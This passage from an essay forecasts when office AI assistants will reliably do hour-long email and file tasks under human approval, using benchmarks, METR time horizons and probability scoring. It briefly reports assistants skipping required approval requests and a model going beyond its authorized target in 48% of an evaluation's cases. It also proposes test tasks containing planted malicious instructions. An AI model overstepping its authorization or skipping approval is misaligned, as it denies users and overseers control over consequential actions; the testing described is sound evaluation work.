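Different definitions explain some of the gap. Mollick's definition excludes most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. Someone could agree with him that AGI is almost here and still think AI is many years from meeting the panel's standard. The panel's dates also assume that the milestone will be reached. Superforecasters gave that an 80% chance, so the year by which they think it will more likely than not have been reached is later than 2047.

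But the panel and the AI Futures Project disagree about how fast AI will improve, and especially about how much it will speed up AI research. Definitions can't explain their disagreement, because being better than top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as demanding as the panel's standard of quality, yet Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds about twenty years earlier. Lifland and colleagues relied most on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, from which they calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The panel answered in April and May, six months before METR published its estimate.

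Both sides' records are reason for caution. The AI Futures Project has changed its dates a lot. Its forecasts became later during 2025, and then its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group expected the more demanding milestone of an AI researcher in 2027. Less than three months before that, even its most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4%. The November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

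Forecasts of distant dates have been less accurate, at least for AI capabilities. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts may also be predicting too late a date for a much nearer milestone. Their median date for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks is 2030, while superforecasters chose 2028. According to Todd, models had already reached three hours by April 2026. At two doublings a year, they would take about nine months to reach eight.

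An assistant that files invoices and waits for approval doesn't need to meet any of these definitions. If the AI Futures Project is right, assistants will be capable enough well before December 2029, and the forecast is more likely to fail because people stop reviewing the assistants' work. In a 2025 footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues similarly predicted that most people would at first refuse to let an assistant buy things without oversight, but that automatic approval of small purchases would become normal over the next few years as people came to trust assistants.

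## How to state, estimate and score a three-year forecast

A forecaster has to define now what would make the forecast true. Otherwise, two people could look at the same assistant in December 2029 and disagree about whether the forecast came true. One might point to a demonstration in which the assistant totals the invoices and waits before sending the email. The other might object that it gets the total right only four times out of five, costs $200 a month and has few users.

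### Fixing the terms

No existing benchmark has quite the right tasks for this forecast. *OS-Omni* (2026) covers Windows, Mac, Linux and phones, but its tasks take a person only 201 seconds on average. *DeskCraft* (2026) comes closer, with professional desktop work and a simulated user who takes part in some tasks. The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are long enough, but many are media editing rather than office work.

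A better test would have 100 new tasks that each take a skilled person 30 to 90 minutes, involve at least two of email, files and documents, and end in one consequential action. The invoice job could be one of them. Ten should contain a malicious instruction in an email or file, and an assistant that follows it fails.

An independent tester runs each task ten times on the product's default settings, which gives 1,000 runs. A run succeeds only if everything is correct when the assistant asks for approval, so a run with an error fails even if a reviewer would catch it. The tester reports both the average success rate and the share of tasks that succeed in all ten runs.

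**Missed approvals.** The 1,000 runs contain 1,000 actions that need approval, so a limit of 0.2% allows two misses. A much lower limit would need a larger test, because even with no misses in 1,000 runs, the assistant's true miss rate could be as high as 0.3%.

**Price and availability.** The price is what an individual pays per month, in December 2026 dollars, for enough use to delegate 20 such tasks. The product must be on sale for both Windows and Mac, without a waiting list.

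A survey counts as users employed adults who, in the past month, had an assistant complete a task that changed their own mail, files or documents, and who reviewed the work before the consequential action. This excludes people who only chat with an AI model and people who have switched approval off.

| Term | Weak version | Middle version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | At least 50% | At least 90% | At least 99% |
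| Tasks that succeed in all ten runs | No minimum | At least 60% | At least 90% |
| Missed approvals | At most 5% | At most 1% | At most 0.2% |
| Price per month | At most $200 | At most $30 | At most $20 |
| On sale in | The United States | The US, the UK and the EU | The US, the UK and the EU |
| Share of employed American adults | No minimum | At least 10% | At least 40% |

A single product has to meet the terms on success, approvals, price and availability, but the share of users can be counted across several products. Other thresholds would be as reasonable, as long as the forecaster chooses them in advance.

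A single test of a product bought in December 2029 would settle the weak version. The middle version also needs a representative survey. With about 1,100 respondents, as in Epoch AI's July survey, a result of 10% has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points, so whoever writes the question should state that the survey's point estimate settles it. The companies' usage logs would be a useful check for the strong version, because people may say they reviewed a draft that they never opened.

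The forecaster should also name a judge and a fallback in case nobody runs the test. The fallback could be to use the best published full-completion score on long office tasks, or to cancel the question.

The weak version of the forecast may be nearly true already. Claude Fable 5.2 probably completes at least half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Approvals could still be a problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed to request 7% of the confirmations it should have in OpenAI's July test.

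### Extrapolating from time horizons

Reliability is the hardest of these terms to estimate three years ahead, and most attempts start from METR's time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time). If the horizon is *H₀* today and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is

*H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)*

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) estimates *D* by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. It then repeats the fit on 10,000 random resamples of the models to get a range of dates. This range is too narrow because it reflects which models happen to be in the data but not which tasks METR chose. The paper also checks the trend by fitting it to older models alone and comparing the prediction with later ones, which any forecaster can do.

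METR originally estimated that AI time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026 with more and longer tasks, gives doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks gave 165 days since 2023, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks.

The newest figures are in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

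METR (2026) warns against reading too much into its time-horizon estimates. It puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the strongest models. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so METR estimated the human time for the rest. The tasks are also tidier than real work. Doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work people can hand over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complex and take longer to fix.

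The growth rate is more dependable than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error would move a forecast date by about five months if horizons double every four months, or about eight months if they double every seven months.

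The November update also tested work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above it" within a year. Writing a summary that doesn't mislead the accountant is closer to this kind of work than totaling invoices is, because a program can more easily check a total.

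### Does work on the screen still lag behind software?

The 40- to 100-fold gap in Ho's forecast comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 study of nine existing benchmarks. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions. Visual computer use was improving at a similar rate but about two years behind.

The evidence on computer use came from only two benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, and METR considered the OSWorld estimate very uncertain. Where METR had only a benchmark's overall score, it estimated a horizon from that score by assuming that each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.

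The same shortcut, which treats every task as having the benchmark's median length, gives rough estimates of what has happened since.

| Date | Result | Implied 50% horizon on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 42.5% on OSWorld (UI-TARS-1.5) | 2 minutes |
| First half of 2026 | 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified (Claude Opus 4.8) | 17 minutes |
| First half of 2026 | 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 20 minutes |
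| November 2026 | Half to two thirds of OSWorld 2.0 (Claude Fable 5.2, inferred) | 1.6 to 3.6 hours |

The two results for Opus 4.8 agree surprisingly well, given that tasks take two minutes on one benchmark and an hour and a half on the other. From spring 2025 to mid-2026, the time horizon for on-screen tasks doubled about every four months, roughly what one would have predicted from METR's study.

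The gap had not clearly narrowed by then. In February, METR measured a software horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about 36 times as long as 20 minutes. If the software horizon doubled once more before summer, the gap was about 70-fold, still within METR's original range.

The gap may have narrowed since. If the best software horizon is now 40 hours, the November row implies a gap of 11 to 25 times. But that row is the least certain in the table because it depends on the full-completion rate inferred earlier. A published full-completion score for Fable 5.2 would remove much of the uncertainty.

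### What fits into three years

If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years and grows by a factor of 512. With a doubling time of seven months, it doubles about five times and grows by a factor of about 35. The next table shows how many doublings different improvements require. The reliability figures assume a constant failure rate.

| Improvement | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
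|---|---|---|---|
| Close a 40-fold gap | 5.32 | 21 months | 37 months |
| Close a 100-fold gap | 6.64 | 27 months | 47 months |
| Go from 50% to 90% success | 2.72 | 11 months | 19 months |
| Go from 50% to 99% success | 6.11 | 24 months | 43 months |
| Close a 40-fold gap and reach 90% | 8.04 | 32 months | 56 months |
| Close a 100-fold gap and reach 99% | 12.75 | 51 months | 89 months |

At the faster rate, an assistant could close the larger gap or reach 99% within three years, but not both. At the slower rate, it could do neither, but it could reach 90% on tasks it now completes half the time.

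A better method is to start from the present horizon for on-screen tasks and estimate how long an assistant will take to become reliable at one-hour tasks. An office assistant doesn't need to match today's software horizon. Matching the software horizon made sense as a target in mid-2025, when the best models could handle about 100 minutes of software work, roughly the length of a substantial office job. That horizon has since grown to a working week, while the invoice task still takes an hour.

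The table below starts from 1.6 hours, the lower of the November figures. METR's own curve requires more doublings than a constant failure rate.

| Success on one-hour tasks | Constant failure rate, 4 or 7 months per doubling | METR's curve, 4 or 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 or 7 months | 7 or 12 months |
| 90% | 8 or 14 months | 12 or 21 months |
| 99% | 22 or 38 months | 28 or 49 months |

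On these assumptions, assistants reach the middle version's 90% average well before December 2029, whether horizons double about every four months or every seven. They reach the strong version's 99% in time only if the four-month pace continues. If the horizon for on-screen work is still near 20 minutes, every date is nine months later at the faster rate and 16 months later at the slower. Assistants would still reach the 90% average in time with a constant failure rate, but on METR's curve with seven-month doubling they would take 37 months, which is slightly too long.

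### Why progress could be slower or faster

In Nguyen and Fithian's software data, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. If office work is similar, the recent rise from 2 minutes to 20 is weak evidence of how soon assistants will master longer jobs.

Task length also explains less about success in office work than in software. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that software trends "transfer only partially" to general computer use, so extrapolating from software may be too optimistic.

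Epoch AI says email in particular may also lag because the assistant often lacks the necessary context. Longer horizons don't supply that context. The proposed test avoids some of this difficulty by putting everything the assistant needs on the computer, so a product could pass and still disappoint its users.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method and also points to slower progress at the top end. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The researchers project 88% to 97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend continues.

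If the odds of success keep growing at the rate that raised success from 60% to 70%, success will reach about 92% in December 2029, but 99% only around 2036. This supports the middle version's average and suggests the strong version is far off. But Mertens and colleagues counted work of minimally sufficient quality, and writing a text is easier than finding the material for it and acting in someone's mailbox.

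AI's growing role in research is the main reason to expect faster progress. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate. Halving a four-month doubling time would fit 18 doublings into three years, enough for every row in the tables. But the latest doubling-time estimate, 3.6 months, already includes models built with AI's help, so applying the speed-up to it could count the same progress twice.

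Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the finding rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits research, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. A company's IT department also won't give an assistant access to its mail just because research is faster.

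Past extrapolations have been both too fast and too slow. In 2025, Epoch AI expected assistants to pass 85% on OSWorld by the end of the year, but the best score by then was 72.6%. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) dates scores above 85% on the corrected version to July 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast that was too slow. Forecasters had expected models' time horizons on problems solved without written reasoning to pass 7 minutes by 2028, but Astra's is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes.

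### Benchmarks that stop measuring

A test becomes less informative as models approach its maximum score. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks the model couldn't do. Broken tasks are also a problem, because if 2% of the tasks in a test are impossible, a perfect assistant scores 98% and fails the strong version. The tester therefore needs to have people try every task before December 2029 and remove any they can't complete.

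The proposed test includes private tasks to keep models from being trained on them, which would raise a model's score without making it better at other work. Developers can train on test tasks by accident, because benchmark tasks and their solutions spread across the web. They can also train on tasks of the same type, which is legitimate but still makes the benchmark easier for the model than real work.

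METR checked for this by leaving out the tasks whose details were public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. METR suspects that the model was just very good at a few of them. That is plausible, because they involve optimization, one of the model's strengths. Whatever the reason, a handful of tasks changed the result by 40%, so the proposed test should not depend heavily on any one kind of office job.

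### Combining the conditions

The middle version needs reliable work, proper approvals, a low price and enough users. Multiplying the separate probabilities is correct only if these conditions are independent. They aren't, because faster progress in AI would make success, approvals and wide use all more likely.

Take an illustrative case with three conditions, each with a 70% chance. Multiplying gives 0.7³, or 34%. Now suppose that there is a 60% chance of fast progress, in which each condition has a 95% chance, and a 40% chance of slow progress, in which each has a 32.5% chance. Each condition still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all three is

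*0.6 × 0.95³ + 0.4 × 0.325³ = 0.53*

The link raises the combined probability from 34% to 53%. If three conditions each have a 70% chance and we don't know how they are linked, the probability that all three hold could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

Multiplying probabilities gives too high an answer when the conditions work against each other. For example, if assistants become very reliable, people have less reason to review their work. Suppose the chance that people keep reviewing is 50% under fast progress and 100% under slow progress, which is again 70% overall. The chance of both reliable work and continued review is then 42%, compared with 49% from multiplying. This matters because the forecast requires a reviewer.

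A forecaster can handle both kinds of link by estimating the conditions in order, each time assuming that the earlier ones hold. They first estimate the chance of reliable work, then the chance of proper approvals if the work is reliable, and so on.

Past adoption helps check the last step. Under two years after ChatGPT's release, 24% of American workers had used generative AI at work, and one in five now hand at least one whole task to AI. To reach the middle version's 10%, about half of that last group would need to move to an assistant that acts on their accounts, and keep reviewing what it does. The strong version's 40% is much harder to reach, because even among workers whose employers gave them Copilot, only about 37% used it in a typical week. The survey question covers a month, which makes 40% somewhat easier to reach, but it also includes people whose employers don't provide an assistant.

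### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. If *fᵢ* is the probability given to question *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no, then for *N* questions

*Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²*

A score of 0 is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives the three versions probabilities of 90%, 60% and 10%, and the weak and middle versions come true.

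| Version | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Strong | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.06 |

If the middle version had failed, its squared error would have been 0.36 and the score about 0.13.

Under this rule, forecasters get the lowest expected error by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the middle version has a 60% chance can expect a squared error of 0.24 by saying 60%, but 0.33 by saying 90% to sound more confident.

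Any product and survey that meet the strong version also meet the other two, so the probabilities can't rise from weak to strong. The outcomes are closely linked, so a good score on all three may reflect one lucky guess about the speed of progress. Adding questions that come due in 2027 and 2028 would give a better record and expose mistakes earlier.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a good example of how to update a forecast in public. In January, she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest software horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By 5 March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she had written that her forecasts were much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is at about her 80th percentile.

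The thresholds in the next table are judgments about what a forecaster should expect to see if the middle version is on course.

| What to watch | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full completion of new, long office tasks | 80% or more by the end of 2027 | Under 60% at the end of 2027 |
| Repeated runs | Half of such tasks succeed ten times out of ten by mid-2028 | Fewer than a third do |
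| Epoch AI's tests on its own work | Several tasks acceptable as delivered by the end of 2027 | None by mid-2028 |
| METR's doubling time | Four months or less through 2027 | More than seven months for a year |
| Missed approvals when instructions are ambiguous | Under 1% in an independent test in 2027 | Above 5% in 2028 |
| Prompt injection | Assistants that can send mail go two years without a large fraud | Companies withdraw sending after an attack |
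| Products | On sale in the EU for $30 a month or less by the end of 2027 | Still previews and waiting lists in 2028 |
| Reviewed delegation in surveys | 5% of workers by the end of 2027 | Under 2% at the end of 2027 |
| Default settings | Assistants still ask before sending email | Major products send without asking |

The Epoch AI row deserves considerable weight because it concerns whole pieces of real work, and Hong found in November that even the newest models fell short. A company's test of its own model deserves less weight. OpenAI reports that in a new evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI built the evaluation after a particular incident, and an office assistant can overstep in many other ways.

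How far an observation should move the estimate depends on how many times as likely it is if the forecast is coming true as if it isn't. The forecaster multiplies the current odds by that ratio. For example, someone who gives the middle version a 40% chance has odds of 2 to 3. If 80% full completion by the end of 2027 is three times as likely if the middle version is coming true as if it isn't, observing it raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. A second benchmark with a similar result should move the estimate much less, because the same improvement in the models probably caused both.
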